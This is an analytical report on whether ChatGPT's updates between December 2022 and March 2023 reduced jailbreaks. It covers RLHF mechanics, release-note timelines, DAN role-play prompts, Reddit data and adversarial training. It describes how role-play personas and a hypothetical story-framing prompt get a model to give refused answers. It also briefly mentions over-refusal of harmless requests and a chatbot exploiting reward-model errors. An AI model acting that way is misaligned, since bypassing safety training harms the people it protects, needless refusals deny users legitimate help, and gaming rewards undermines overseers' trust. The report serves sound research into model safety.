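# OpenAI's ChatGPT updates against jailbreaks, December 2022 to March 2023

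## What ChatGPT was at launch, and what a jailbreak is

ChatGPT is a chatbot that OpenAI, an artificial-intelligence company in San Francisco, released on 30 November 2022. Users type questions or requests in ordinary language and can follow up on the answers. It was free at launch, and OpenAI described it as a research preview, meaning an unfinished product on which it wanted public feedback. The company had trained the model to refuse certain requests, such as for hate speech or help with stealing a car. Within days users had found wordings that got round these refusals, and people came to call such wordings jailbreaks. OpenAI then spent months updating the model, partly to block them.

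### How OpenAI trained it

Training had two phases. In the first, pre-training, a neural network learns to predict the next word in a large dataset that includes parts of the internet. The resulting model is good at continuing text but much worse at doing what someone asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes a hand-picked example in which GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was asked what a list in a piece of code was for and produced four multiple-choice options but no answer. The second phase, fine-tuning, continues the training on a much smaller set of examples that people have prepared.

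OpenAI built ChatGPT by fine-tuning a pre-trained model from the GPT-3.5 series, the successor to GPT-3. According to its launch post (OpenAI, 2022), it used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with the same methods as InstructGPT, the instruction-following model that Ouyang and colleagues had built, apart from slight differences in data collection.

In the first stage of training, human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and a model gave them suggestions. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT examples, converted to dialogue, and trained ChatGPT to imitate the trainers' replies.

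OpenAI then took messages that the chatbot had written in conversations with trainers, generated several alternatives to each, and had the trainers rank them by quality. It used these rankings to train a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and a reply and outputs a single number, the score. In the method Ouyang and colleagues describe for InstructGPT, if reply A scores d points more than reply B, the estimated probability that a person would prefer A is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to minimise −log of the probability that the model assigned to the person's actual choice, so the penalty is largest when the model is confidently wrong. Each labeler ranked four to nine replies at a time, so one ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs of replies.

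Reinforcement learning came last. The chatbot writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation changes the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely. In InstructGPT's case the quantity to maximise was, in its main part,

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where r is the reward model's score for reply y to prompt x, π is the probability that the chatbot being trained gives to that reply, and π₀ is the probability that the imitation-only model gives to it. The second term is a leash. The further the chatbot drifts from the imitation stage, the more it pays, and β sets how much. The leash is there because a reward model is only an approximation of human judgement, and a chatbot that chases its scores too hard ends up exploiting its mistakes.

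The approximation was fairly rough. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the preferences of some labelers and tested them on those of others, the models predicted the second group's preferences 69.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Roughly 40 labelers supplied example answers to about 13,000 prompts and ranked answers to about 33,000. OpenAI's launch post has no corresponding figures for ChatGPT.

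OpenAI can repeat the ranking and reinforcement stages. People rank the newest model's replies, and OpenAI uses the rankings to train a new reward model, which it then uses to train a new chatbot. OpenAI did this several times before the launch. Where its later updates drew on users' feedback, that feedback went into the same kind of process.

### Where the refusals came from

OpenAI did not program ChatGPT's refusals. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at the company, told MIT Technology Review that the model "just automatically learned refusal behavior" through training on human preferences (Heaven, 2023, *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*).

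"Automatically" describes the mechanism accurately but could mislead about the cause, because InstructGPT had been through nearly the same training and mostly did not refuse. Ouyang and colleagues had told the labelers producing its training data to put helpfulness first, because doing otherwise raised design questions that they left to later work. They wrote that perhaps their models' greatest limitation was that the models usually followed the user's instructions even when that could cause harm. InstructGPT was better than GPT-3 at following instructions, including bad ones. When asked to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced much more toxic outputs than GPT-3 did.

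Something therefore changed between InstructGPT and ChatGPT, and the most likely candidate is what OpenAI asked its raters to do. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team (the group working on making AI do what its users want), told Heaven that the company wanted the model to be helpful, truthful and nontoxic, and that it had to write a refusal message when a user asked for something it was not supposed to do. OpenAI also gave its reviewers written guidelines, which Kopytoff (2023), in *‘I can’t answer that’*, reported were dated July 2022, four months before the launch, and revised in December in light of what had happened since. Under the guidelines, ChatGPT should decline to produce, among other things, text that promotes hate on the basis of a protected characteristic and text that glorifies violence. On subjects such as terrorism, it could describe the arguments of historical movements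 but should not argue for them in its own voice.

OpenAI could not predict everything users would type, so its guidelines outlined a few categories, which reviewers used to rate replies to example inputs. The model then had to generalise from those ratings to other prompts. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) describes this process and compares it to training a dog.

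Generalisation of this kind produces some behaviour that nobody asked for. ChatGPT opened many replies with "As a language model trained by OpenAI" because raters ranked the phrase highly, according to Leike, not because OpenAI had written it in. Generalisation also fails to cover some cases. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT often went along with questions that rested on a false premise, and they suspected that the training data held too few such questions for the model to learn from. They proposed having people hunt for the model's worst behaviour and adding what they found to the training data. They were not writing about jailbreaks, but the diagnosis carries over easily. A model that has learned to refuse from examples may not refuse a harmful request in a form unlike any of them. The obvious repair is to add more examples, but it is less clear whether this can ever keep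 up with new forms of request.

### What counts as a jailbreak

Heaven described jailbreaking as users tricking ChatGPT into behaving badly. For judging the updates, it is more useful to define a jailbreak slightly more narrowly, as a prompt written to make a model give an answer it was trained to refuse. One simple kind asks the model to play a character who has no rules, then asks that character the same forbidden question. The model was trained both to do as users ask and to refuse certain things, and the harmless-looking instruction to play a part makes it more likely to answer.

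On this definition, some of ChatGPT's bad answers were not jailbreaks. If someone asked a plain question and got a racist reply, the model had failed to refuse, but the user had not bypassed any safeguard. Early accounts did not separate the two. *Users Bypassed ChatGPT's Content Filters with Ease* is an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. It dates the incident to 30 November 2022, the day of release, and lists eleven reports, seven of them from 2022, within about a month of release. Several of the eleven are mainly about bias in ChatGPT's answers, and the number of press reports reflects journalists' interest at least as much as how often jailbreaks worked.

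*Testing Ways to Bypass ChatGPT's Safety Features* (2022) reports that people had broken the safety features "in less than a day". The text, held in the AI Incident Database, is a copy of a post on the discussion forum LessWrong from the first week after the release, and the claim is one user's impression, not a measurement. That user had already begun collecting jailbreaks and checking whether they still worked, so within a week of the launch some users assumed that a jailbreak might stop working.

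### What OpenAI conceded at launch

This was consistent with what OpenAI had said at launch. In its list of limitations, the company wrote that ChatGPT "will sometimes respond to harmful instructions" or show bias, despite efforts to teach it to refuse. It added that it was using its Moderation API, a separate filter that screens text for unsafe content, but expected the filter to miss some unsafe material and block some harmless material.

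Another item on the list was that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible nonsense. OpenAI said this was hard to fix partly because training the model to be more careful makes it "decline questions that it can answer correctly". That concerns caution about factual errors, but caution about harm involves the same trade-off. By February 2023 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT was refusing some things it should not refuse and failing to refuse some things it should. Reducing one of these errors can easily make the other worse. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal, and it is the main drawback to weigh against any gain in resistance to jailbreaks.

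OpenAI also warned that the model was sensitive to phrasing. It might claim not to know the answer to a question, then answer correctly after a slight rewording. That example was about knowledge, but a jailbreak also rewords a request, so a model this sensitive to phrasing was unlikely to refuse consistently.

### How OpenAI tested it, and why staff thought the risk acceptable

The staff Heaven interviewed described several kinds of testing. One was red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its faults. Leike said that everybody at OpenAI tried to break the model, and that outside groups did the same. Trusted users had early access and sent comments. John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, said that beta testers had been using earlier versions for a few months, and that before the launch the company confirmed that its models seemed "a bit more factual and safe" than others. He called these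 evaluations limited and gave no figures for them. His main worry was that the model made things up.

According to reporting that Willison (2023), a programmer, quoted on his blog, many employees, including some in safety roles, did not notice that ChatGPT had launched. The passage probably comes from Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel's article "Inside the Chaos at OpenAI", which Willison recommended the same day. This seems to conflict with Leike's "everybody", although staff could have attacked the model in testing and still missed a quiet release. Doubts on the eve of the launch seem to have been about quality. In a podcast that OpenAI (2025) released, Mark Chen, by then its chief research officer, recalled that Ilya Sutskever had asked the model ten hard questions the night before and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable. Chen's story was about whether the public would find ChatGPT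 impressive.

OpenAI's safety argument for releasing ChatGPT was based on a comparison with existing models. Agarwal told Heaven that GPT-3.5 had been available to software developers for months and also produced all the kinds of unwanted output that testers got from ChatGPT. The team therefore did not regard ChatGPT as "a completely new risk". Schulman likewise reasoned that ChatGPT was ready to release if it was better than the models already available.

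As a claim about the model this was reasonable, and nothing in the record contradicts it, but it compares models without considering how many people used them. OpenAI had never pitched the earlier versions to the general public, and it underestimated how many people would use ChatGPT. In the passage Willison quoted, the highest guess in a staff betting pool was 100,000 users in the first week, and the real number passed a million within five days. After two months it was over 30 million, according to the Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*. Even if each user was no more likely than a developer had been to find a way past a refusal, far more people were now trying, and they could show one another what worked. Agarwal herself said that ChatGPT's popularity had turned problems the company already knew about into critical ones.

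Agarwal and Leike both said in March 2023 that jailbreaks had not surprised OpenAI. Agarwal said users had to use convoluted methods to get bad answers, but in the same interview she said it was "quite easy" to write prompts that stopped the model refusing. Both statements may be true, since a method that is complicated to invent can be easy to copy.

By then OpenAI had updated ChatGPT several times and was adding the jailbreaks it found to its training data. Leike was optimistic that this would make much of the jailbreaking a lot harder, but unsure whether the problem would ever go away entirely. His hope could come true in a weak sense if the model learned to refuse last month's prompts while users wrote new ones just as often and as easily. In the stronger sense, which engineers would call convergence, new jailbreaks would also become rarer or harder to find with each round of fixes. Did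 OpenAI's repeated fixes between December 2022 and March 2023 make jailbreaks rarer and harder to find, or only replace one set with another?

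## The dated updates, from 30 November 2022 to 14 March 2023

To judge whether OpenAI's fixes worked, we need to know when the company changed the model. The main record is OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, a help page that lists changes to the product back to December 2022. OpenAI can edit the page at any time, but at least the 30 January entry still has the wording that *Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT* (Frieder, Pinchetti and colleagues, 2023) quoted from the page as it stood in April 2023.

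The notes cover the chatbot, not the models that OpenAI sells to software developers. On 1 March 2023 the company opened ChatGPT's model to developers through an API, which lets other programs send text to the model and get replies. Developers could choose gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, a snapshot, or dated copy, of the model that OpenAI would leave unchanged. The date of the API's opening comes from *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), which includes a timeline of releases compiled from OpenAI's announcements and documentation.

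In the table, the second column counts days from the row above, whichever users that row affected.

| Date | Days since previous change | What OpenAI wrote | Who received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | – | Launch, before the first release note | Everyone |
| 15 December 2022 | 15 | ChatGPT is "now less likely to refuse to answer questions" | Everyone |
| 9 January 2023 | 25 | "Generally better across a wide range of topics", with improved factuality | Everyone |
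| 30 January 2023 | 21 | "Improved factuality and mathematical capabilities" | Everyone |
| 9 February 2023 | 10 | A choice between Default, the standard model, and Turbo, a test version "optimized for speed" | Paying users, in stages |
| 13 February 2023 | 4 | Free model: "performance" updated "in order to serve more users". Paid plan: the former Turbo becomes the default | Free and paying users, with different changes |
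| 1 March 2023 | 16 | No release note; ChatGPT's model opens to developers, with the 0301 snapshot | Developers |
| 14 March 2023 | 13 | GPT-4, with better reasoning, more creativity and a better grasp of complex instructions | Paying users; "no updates to free accounts" |

OpenAI did not mention jailbreaks in any of these notes. It mentioned refusals once, on 15 December, when it told users to expect fewer of them. Any claim that a specific version, such as that of 9 January, fixed a particular jailbreak is therefore an inference from how ChatGPT behaved.

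By March 2023, however, OpenAI was adding the jailbreaks it found to its training data, and phrases like "among other improvements" (15 December) or "generally better" (9 January) could refer to almost any change. OpenAI also had an obvious reason not to announce that it had blocked a prompt, since doing so would have advertised the prompt. According to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023), the company updated ChatGPT regularly but tended not to discuss how it dealt with particular loopholes, and it declined to comment on the one the article covered.

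The only change to refusals that OpenAI announced on 15 December made ChatGPT refuse less, which doesn't fit well with the idea that each update made it stricter. The launch two weeks earlier had led to a series of stories about people getting round its refusals. OpenAI was most likely responding to over-refusal, which most users would have run into more often than jailbreaks. The same update may still have included a jailbreak fix, since one round of training can loosen some refusals and tighten others, but the note gave users no reason to expect one.

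### How often the model changed, and for whom

OpenAI recorded changes to the free plan every two to four weeks until mid-February, at intervals of 15, 25, 21 and 14 days. After 13 February it recorded no further change to the free model for at least 29 days, while paying users got GPT-4.

Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told The Washington Post in December that the company was updating ChatGPT's model every week. That would mean five or six updates from the launch to 9 January, but the notes for those forty days list two. Murati may have been describing a plan, or changes that OpenAI thought too small for a note.

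If she meant it literally, a version label may not identify a single model. On 15 December OpenAI told users they could confirm they had the update by looking for "ChatGPT Dec 15 Version" at the bottom of the screen. Outside testers then used such dates to say which ChatGPT they had tested. With unrecorded updates in between, two people who tested "the 15 December version" on 16 December and on 5 January may have tested slightly different models.

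From 9 February, ChatGPT was no longer a single model, because subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid plan, could choose between Default and Turbo. On 13 February OpenAI made Turbo, the faster version, the default for these subscribers and said it would keep the older one "for a while". On 10 May it retired a model it called Legacy (GPT-3.5), which was probably that older version.

The 13 February change to the free model is the hardest to interpret. Serving more users sounds like a matter of speed or running costs, which need not affect what the model refuses. But if OpenAI switched to a model that was cheaper to run, refusals could have changed by accident. The note is one sentence long and doesn't show whether either happened.

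By mid-March, a ChatGPT user might be on the free model, the faster paid model, the older paid model or GPT-4, while developers had the March snapshot. A late-February complaint that "ChatGPT" had started refusing some prompt is of limited use unless the user gave their plan and version, which users rarely did.

### Claims that a jailbreak had stopped working

Most of the dated claims about fixes concern DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a role-play jailbreak. A 22-year-old student, whom The Washington Post identified only as Walker, posted it on a ChatGPT forum on Reddit in December 2022. The Post traced the prompt's history to mid-February. The online meme encyclopedia Know Your Meme dates two of the later versions in its entry *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak*, and Vice covered the February versions soon after they appeared. In April, Fortune (2023) reported on how a different role-play prompt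 fared with GPT-4.

A good match between a claim and an update requires a dated claim, a model change shortly before it, and some separate evidence that the change affected refusals. The claims do not meet this standard very well.

| What people reported | When | Nearest recorded change | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first DAN prompt failed for some users "within days" (The Washington Post) | December 2022, or possibly early January | 15 December, which OpenAI said would reduce refusals | Poor |
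| OpenAI "cracked down" on jailbreaks around the time of DAN 3.0 (Know Your Meme) | About 9 January | 9 January | Fair |
| Asking ChatGPT to "pretend" to be DAN was no longer enough (The Washington Post) | Early February | 30 January | Fair |
| Users wrote a new DAN each time OpenAI caught up (Vice) | February, with no date for any fix | None identifiable | Too vague to grade |
| A known prompt worked "only occasionally" with GPT-4 (Fortune) | 8 April | 14 March | Good, but for a new model |

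The first claim fits the dated updates worst. If Walker posted his prompt before 15 December, the only recorded update that could have broken it was one that OpenAI presented as loosening refusals. If he posted it afterwards, no recorded update could have broken it before 9 January. The prompt also failed only in part. Users found that ChatGPT refused certain questions even as DAN, including some about COVID-19, and that reminding it to stay in character did not help. Walker and others suspected, from the refusals alone, that OpenAI was closing the loopholes he had found. That is possible, particularly if Murati's weekly updates were real.

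The date in the 9 January claim matches an update exactly, but the source is weak. Know Your Meme gives 9 January as the day DAN 3.0 came out and puts the crackdown only "around" then. Users would have had to write DAN 3.0 within hours to be responding to the 9 January update, so they were more likely responding to something earlier. The match is still better than poor, because David Rozado (2023) reported in *The Political Biases of ChatGPT* that the 9 January version refused some political quiz questions that the 15 December version had answered. These were ordinary survey questions, not jailbreak attempts, but the refusals suggest that the update made ChatGPT more likely to refuse.

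Of the DAN claims, the early February one best matches a dated update. Walker told the Post that users had noticed a whole style of wording losing its effect, which is harder to put down to one unlucky attempt. According to the Post, they realised this in February. They responded with a more elaborate prompt, DAN 5.0, which appeared on 4 February, five days after the 30 January update. A fix in that update would explain the change, but OpenAI described the update as an improvement in factuality and mathematics, so the timing is the only evidence of a fix.

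The version numbers of the DAN prompts do not match the updates either. Users had reached DAN 3.0 by 9 January, after at least two rewrites since Walker's post, but the notes show at most one model change in that time. Two more versions had appeared by 4 February, while the notes add one change on 30 January, or two changes if the 9 January update is included. By the time Vice wrote about DAN, there was a DAN 6.0 and another prompt called SAM. OpenAI probably changed the model more often than it recorded, and users probably also rewrote DAN for other reasons, such as to make it more reliable or to get credit for a new version. The version numbers alone are not enough to tell how much each contributed.

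The link between a model and its behaviour is firmer for GPT-4. Fortune named the model, and OpenAI said publicly that GPT-4 had stronger restrictions than its predecessors on what it would answer. This was the only new model in the period that OpenAI itself connected with tighter refusals, though it did not do so in the release note. However, "only occasionally" is an impression, not a count. OpenAI offered GPT-4 to paying users alongside the older models and did not change the free model that day, so a prompt that mostly failed on GPT-4 could have kept working for everybody else. Subscribers also had fewer chances to try prompts on GPT-4 because OpenAI capped their messages, adjusting the cap to demand.

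All of these claims also have a selection problem, because people post when a favourite prompt stops working but seldom when it keeps working. A prompt can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next, because ChatGPT can give different replies to the same message. OpenAI could presumably have changed its separate filter without releasing a new version of the model. Users trying DAN prompts may therefore have struggled to tell a change in the model from a change in the filter or a run of bad luck.

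### What outside tests of named versions showed

A prompt can also stop working because of an update that wasn't aimed at it. The clearest evidence comes from a study of mathematics prompts, which was more careful than any test of jailbreaks at the time. Frieder and colleagues gave 709 prompts, ranging from school algebra to olympiad problems and exercises from graduate textbooks, to both the 9 January and the 30 January versions of ChatGPT. They rated each answer by hand from 1 to 5 and stored a date with it, which identifies the version that produced it.

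OpenAI's release note had described the 30 January version as better at mathematics, and this test checked that claim directly. The average rating rose from 3.20 to 3.29, both below the researchers' pass mark of 3.5.

The rise is about as small as chance could make it. Individual ratings varied a great deal, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about 1.25. If two versions were equally good, their averages over 709 prompts would still differ, typically by about

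1.25 × √(2/709) ≈ 0.07

and the observed difference was 0.09. This calculation treats the two sets of ratings as independent. They were not quite, since both versions answered the same prompts, and allowing for that would probably make the rise look a little more real. It would still be tiny. The test could certainly detect a large improvement, because GPT-4 averaged 4.15 on a subset of 170 prompts that the researchers had chosen to be representative of the whole.

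The questions ChatGPT did well on did change between the two January versions. On the same subset, they earned a rating of 4 about equally often, but fewer than half of the prompts that earned it were the same for both. Frieder and colleagues called this surprising. Chance will account for some of the change, for the reason already given, and the update for the rest.

If jailbreaks behaved like the mathematics prompts, some would have stopped working on 30 January and others would have started, with the overall rate barely changing, even though OpenAI had targeted none of them. Users watching DAN would have seen it fail and concluded that OpenAI had fixed it. Few people would have noticed prompts that failed in January but would have worked in February, because people tend to give up on prompts that fail. This is only an analogy, since refusing is a different skill from proving theorems and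 OpenAI trained specifically for it. But it does mean that a prompt failing soon after an update is weak evidence of a deliberate fix.

Rozado's tests of ChatGPT's political answers illustrate how easily someone can read intention into a change. He tested ChatGPT in three rounds. The first, on 5 and 6 December, used four quizzes that sort people by their politics, including one from the Pew Research Center. In *Where Does ChatGPT Fall on the Political Compass?*, published in Reason, he reported that all four classed ChatGPT's answers as left-leaning.

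Rozado repeated the quizzes about two weeks later, after the 15 December update. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT has left-wing bias*, the results on three of the four had moved towards the centre. He wrote that something appeared to have changed. He thought OpenAI was steering the model towards neutrality, and he welcomed this. After the 9 January update, he ran fifteen tests on the model, and fourteen gave left-leaning results. He now described his two December rounds as preliminary and based on limited data.

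The simpler explanation is that the model leaned left throughout and that four quizzes were too few to be reliable, though the results could also mean that OpenAI corrected a bias on 15 December and let it return on 9 January. The Decoder also cites a paper by German researchers from early January, which supports the simpler explanation. In three preregistered experiments, they put 630 political statements to ChatGPT and found a pro-environmental, left-libertarian leaning. Given the date, they must have tested a December version, though perhaps not the one that Rozado thought had moved to the centre. Rozado's second and third rounds are also not strictly comparable, because he added eleven tests in between.

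The parallel with DAN is fairly close. Rozado had standard questions, a public archive of the first round's dialogues, and an update between his first two rounds. That was much more than the Reddit users had, and he still had to retract his conclusion about what OpenAI had done. His observation that the 9 January version refused quiz questions its predecessor had answered was safer, because it was about behaviour and others could check it against saved dialogues. No number of quizzes could have established that OpenAI had moderated the model, because that claim was about the company's motives.

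### How much people talked about jailbreaks

User claims about particular prompts are scattered, but Reddit posts can also be counted. Dai and colleagues collected 137,154 posts from r/ChatGPT, Reddit's main forum about the chatbot, covering December 2022 to November 2025. They used an algorithm to find recurring topics, then used a language model to check three times whether each post belonged to each topic, and kept the majority result.

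Posts about jailbreak prompts or techniques peaked in March 2023 at 3.8% of all posts and had fallen to 0.4% by November 2025. Posts about DAN and similar personas also peaked in March 2023, at 2.0%, and had fallen to 0.3% by November 2025, but this second decline was not statistically significant in the study's test. A post could count towards both topics, so the two shares cannot be added together.

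These figures measure how much users discussed jailbreaks, not whether the jailbreaks worked. Dai and colleagues treat the frequency of a topic as a sign of what users think is worth posting about, and they attribute a decline mainly to a loss of novelty. On that reading, talk of jailbreaks would have faded after March 2023 even if they had all kept working. It would also have faded if the jailbreaks had stopped working or if their writers had moved to more specialised forums. The researchers left out posts that users had deleted or moderators had removed, so if moderators later became stricter about jailbreak posts, the decline would look steeper than it was.

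The March 2023 peak in talk of jailbreaks is also hard to interpret. OpenAI had recorded four changes to the free model by then, and interest would probably have dropped sooner if those changes had made jailbreaking hopeless. But DAN 5.0 had gone viral in February, and newspapers had explained it to people who had never heard of the forum, so the March figure may mostly reflect a new audience. OpenAI also released GPT-4 in the middle of March, which gave people a reason to try old prompts again.

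The study cannot show whether discussion rose or fell after each update, so it cannot reveal a wave of complaints about broken prompts on 10 or 31 January, which would support the inferred fixes. Dai and colleagues discarded December 2022 as a settling-in period, which removes the 15 December update and probably the whole time the first DAN prompt was in use. They averaged the remaining figures over thirty days, which would flatten any burst shorter than a week. When they looked for points where a trend changed direction, they considered only twelve major releases, the earliest being the opening of the API on 1 March 2023. The list omitted the January and February updates and the arrival of GPT-4 on 14 March.

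Posts about censorship or content policy declined less than posts about jailbreaks. They made up 5.9% of the forum's posts in January 2023, a larger share than jailbreak posts ever reached, and still made up 5.4% in November 2025. This broad topic includes posts from people whom ChatGPT had refused something harmless and from people who wanted something it was right to refuse. The 15 December note had at least announced an improvement for the first group.

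## How user feedback and known jailbreaks became training data

OpenAI's release notes give the dates of its updates but almost nothing about the data behind them. Judging by interviews and later documents, the company repeatedly released a model, collected its failures and trained on them. Liam Fedus, a scientist who worked on ChatGPT, described much the same process to Heaven. Whether this process can make jailbreaks rarer depends on which failures the company collects. Most of the ways users could report failures were better at catching wrong answers and needless refusals than jailbreaks.

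### Ratings, prizes and extra messages

The most visible feedback channel was the thumbs-down button next to each reply, which came with a comment box. In its launch post, OpenAI asked users to report problematic replies, and the separate filter's mistakes, through the interface. How the company used these reports in the first three months is much less clear. According to OpenAI's product page *GPT-4*, the company used feedback from ChatGPT users to improve that model's behaviour. The release notes for ChatGPT's own updates from December to February contain no similar statement. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases ChatGPT update and new embedding model* (2022) guessed that OpenAI had probably tuned the 15 December version on feedback from the first two weeks.

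OpenAI also ran a contest for feedback on harmful or untruthful replies. The rules, *ChatGPT Feedback Contest* (2022), let adult users in most countries enter between 30 November and 31 December 2022, and up to twenty of them would win $500 each in API credits. Three employees were to score the entries in January on three equally weighted criteria: whether the feedback concerned harms in "real-world, non-adversarial conditions", whether it taught OpenAI something new, and whether it suggested ways of hearing from more groups of people. The first criterion also broke ties.

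A jailbreak is adversarial by definition, so an entry about one would have scored badly on the contest's most important criterion, though it could still have earned points for novelty if nobody had reported it before. OpenAI credited the idea for the contest partly to work on bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. But the contest mostly rewarded reports of ordinary use going wrong, whereas security bounties usually reward attacks. That was a reasonable priority for a product with millions of users, and it made the contest a poor source of jailbreaks. The rules gave OpenAI a permanent licence to use entries for its business purposes, which would presumably cover training, but there is no evidence that any entry was used that way. The judges had until 31 January to finish, so the winning entries are very unlikely to have shaped the January updates unless staff acted on them as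 they came in.

The 15 December release note, which a user copied to a discussion site as *ChatGPT Dec 15 update*, added another incentive to give feedback. OpenAI was testing a daily cap on messages, and users subject to the cap could get more messages by giving feedback. OpenAI said the cap was meant to protect the quality of the service for all users, while Tech Monitor, a technology news site, thought it was also a way to get more feedback. The offer went to the heaviest users, and nothing in the note suggests that a careful report earned more than a careless one, so users who just wanted more messages had little reason to rate answers carefully. If OpenAI trained on these ratings without checking them, some of its training data would have been noise.

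### Conversations that reviewers read

OpenAI could also learn from conversations on which users had left no feedback. There were millions of these after the launch, and OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT warned users that trainers might review their conversations to improve the company's systems.

This process is described most fully for GPT-4, which OpenAI taught when to refuse using a large set of prompts sorted by subject. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the main source of these prompts as production traffic, meaning what people had typed into OpenAI's products, "with consent from users". That consent was probably no more than accepting the terms of use. OpenAI's moderation filter, GPT-4 itself and human reviewers sorted the prompts into content categories. OpenAI also added prompts from its red-teamers, other datasets and models it had asked to write them.

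Reviewing stored conversations could catch jailbreaks that users did not report with the thumbs-down button, because a successful jailbreak left a record on OpenAI's servers either way. These records were hard to find. Reviewers could read only a tiny share of the traffic, and many jailbreaks disguised a forbidden request as something else, which may also have hidden it from the software that sorted the prompts. OpenAI published no figures on how many jailbreaks it found this way, and it left details of how its datasets were built out of the GPT-4 report, citing competition and safety.

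### Viral jailbreaks and private reports

The best-documented route for jailbreaks was much less systematic. Agarwal told Heaven that in the weeks after the launch, OpenAI's staff assessed each of the worst examples people had found, many of them jailbreaks, and discussed how to fix it. Leike said that some had gone viral on Twitter and that other people had contacted OpenAI quietly. "When we find jailbreaks, we add them to our training and testing data," Agarwal said. She added that everything the company was seeing fed into a future model, so a jailbreak that staff found in January could keep working until OpenAI released a version trained on it.

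Her statement is the firmest on record that known jailbreaks became training data, and she was in a position to know. But she gave no numbers and did not name any jailbreak or the update that first included one.

Agarwal's mention of testing data also matters for judging the fixes. If OpenAI trained a model on a hundred jailbreaks and then tested it on the same hundred, a perfect score would show that the model had learned those prompts, but very little about how it would handle new ones. Testing for resistance to new jailbreaks requires holding some back from training, ideally whole styles of prompt and not only individual wordings. Agarwal did not explain how OpenAI divided the jailbreaks between training and testing.

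Private reports may have counted for less than public ones. Vaibhav Kumar, a Georgia Institute of Technology student who had been jailbreaking ChatGPT almost since its release, told Tech Monitor that he emailed OpenAI about his methods and got no reply until they had spread on Reddit and Twitter. His experience alone doesn't establish a policy, and OpenAI may have used his reports without answering them. Prioritizing viral jailbreaks would make sense, though, because a prompt that thousands of people are copying does more damage than one sent only to OpenAI. But the training data would then lean towards jailbreaks that were entertaining enough to share.

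OpenAI also gave jailbreak writers mixed signals. In April 2023 a spokesperson told Fortune that the company encouraged people to push the limits of its models and learned from what they did, but also warned about users who kept entering prompts that broke its policies. According to OpenAI's GPT-4 report, the penalties for repeated violations ranged from a warning to a temporary suspension and, in severe cases, a ban. Someone who spent weeks testing jailbreaks, intending to report them, would have looked to an automated system much like someone who meant harm.

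### Adversarial training

Waiting for users to find jailbreaks is slow, so OpenAI also tried to produce its own. Heaven reported that its researchers were using adversarial training, which means adding attacks that worked to the training data, together with the behaviour the developers wanted instead. In his account, the work went as follows:

1. One chatbot plays the adversary and writes text meant to make a second chatbot break its usual constraints.
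2. The second chatbot replies.
3. If the reply is one that it should not have given, the attack has succeeded.
4. OpenAI adds the successful attack to ChatGPT's training data, in the hope that the model learns to ignore attacks like it.

Heaven does not say who or what made the judgement in step 3. It could have been a person, a filter or another model. The choice matters because a judge that misses a harmful reply discards a useful attack, while one that is too strict trains the model to refuse harmless requests.

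Leyla Hujer, chief technology officer of Preamble, a safety company that worked with OpenAI, told Tech Monitor that people usually found jailbreaks by trial and error. Preamble had found this so tedious, she said, that it had started using one language model to attack another, with the attacker trying repeatedly until something unexpected happened. Hujer expected jailbreaks to be hard to prevent altogether because human language is so complex. For GPT-4, OpenAI also collected rankings from labelers who deliberately tried to get round the model's intended behaviour. The company wrote that training on these rankings made the model more robust but did not fully solve the problem.

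Automation makes attacks easy to generate, but doesn't guarantee variety. An attacking chatbot is limited by its training and instructions, unlike the Reddit users. If it mostly generates variations on a familiar role-play, the defender will mainly learn to refuse that role-play. Heaven's article describes the method but gives no success rates from before or after the training, so it doesn't show how well the method worked.

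### One example, from failure to score

A harmless hypothetical example shows how a failure could lead to a change in the model. Suppose OpenAI had trained a chatbot never to reveal the ending of a certain detective novel, and the chatbot refuses when asked directly. If a user then asks for a bedtime story in which the detective looks back on the case, and the chatbot gives the ending away, that prompt is a jailbreak under this report's definition.

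Staff save the prompt and put two replies next to it. Reply A is the story with the ending in it. Reply B is a short refusal with an offer to tell a different story. Suppose the existing reward model, which has mostly seen people rewarding good stories, gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. By the formula for InstructGPT, it is then predicting that a person would prefer the refusal with a probability of

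1 / (1 + e^(2 − 1)) ≈ 27%

A labeler who knows the rule about the ending ranks B above A. The reward model predicted the opposite, so its penalty is −log(0.27), or about 1.3. Training lowers the penalty by adjusting the two scores. After enough examples, A might score 0.5 and B 2.5, which raises the predicted preference for B, the refusal, to about 88% and lowers the penalty to about 0.13.

So far only the reward model has changed. The chatbot still has to go through reinforcement learning, with its penalty for drifting from the imitation-only version. Say that version gives away the ending 90% of the time and refuses 10% of the time, so the odds of a refusal are 1 to 9. If these are the only two possible replies, the odds that give the best trade-off between score and drift are

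new odds = old odds × e^(score lead / β)

where the score lead is 2 points and β sets how much drifting costs. With β at 1, the odds rise to about 0.8 to 1, and the chatbot refuses about 45% of the time. With β at 0.5, it refuses about 86% of the time. The labeler's ranking and the reward model are the same in both cases. A jailbreak can therefore be in the training data, with a correct ranking, and still work on some attempts after the update.

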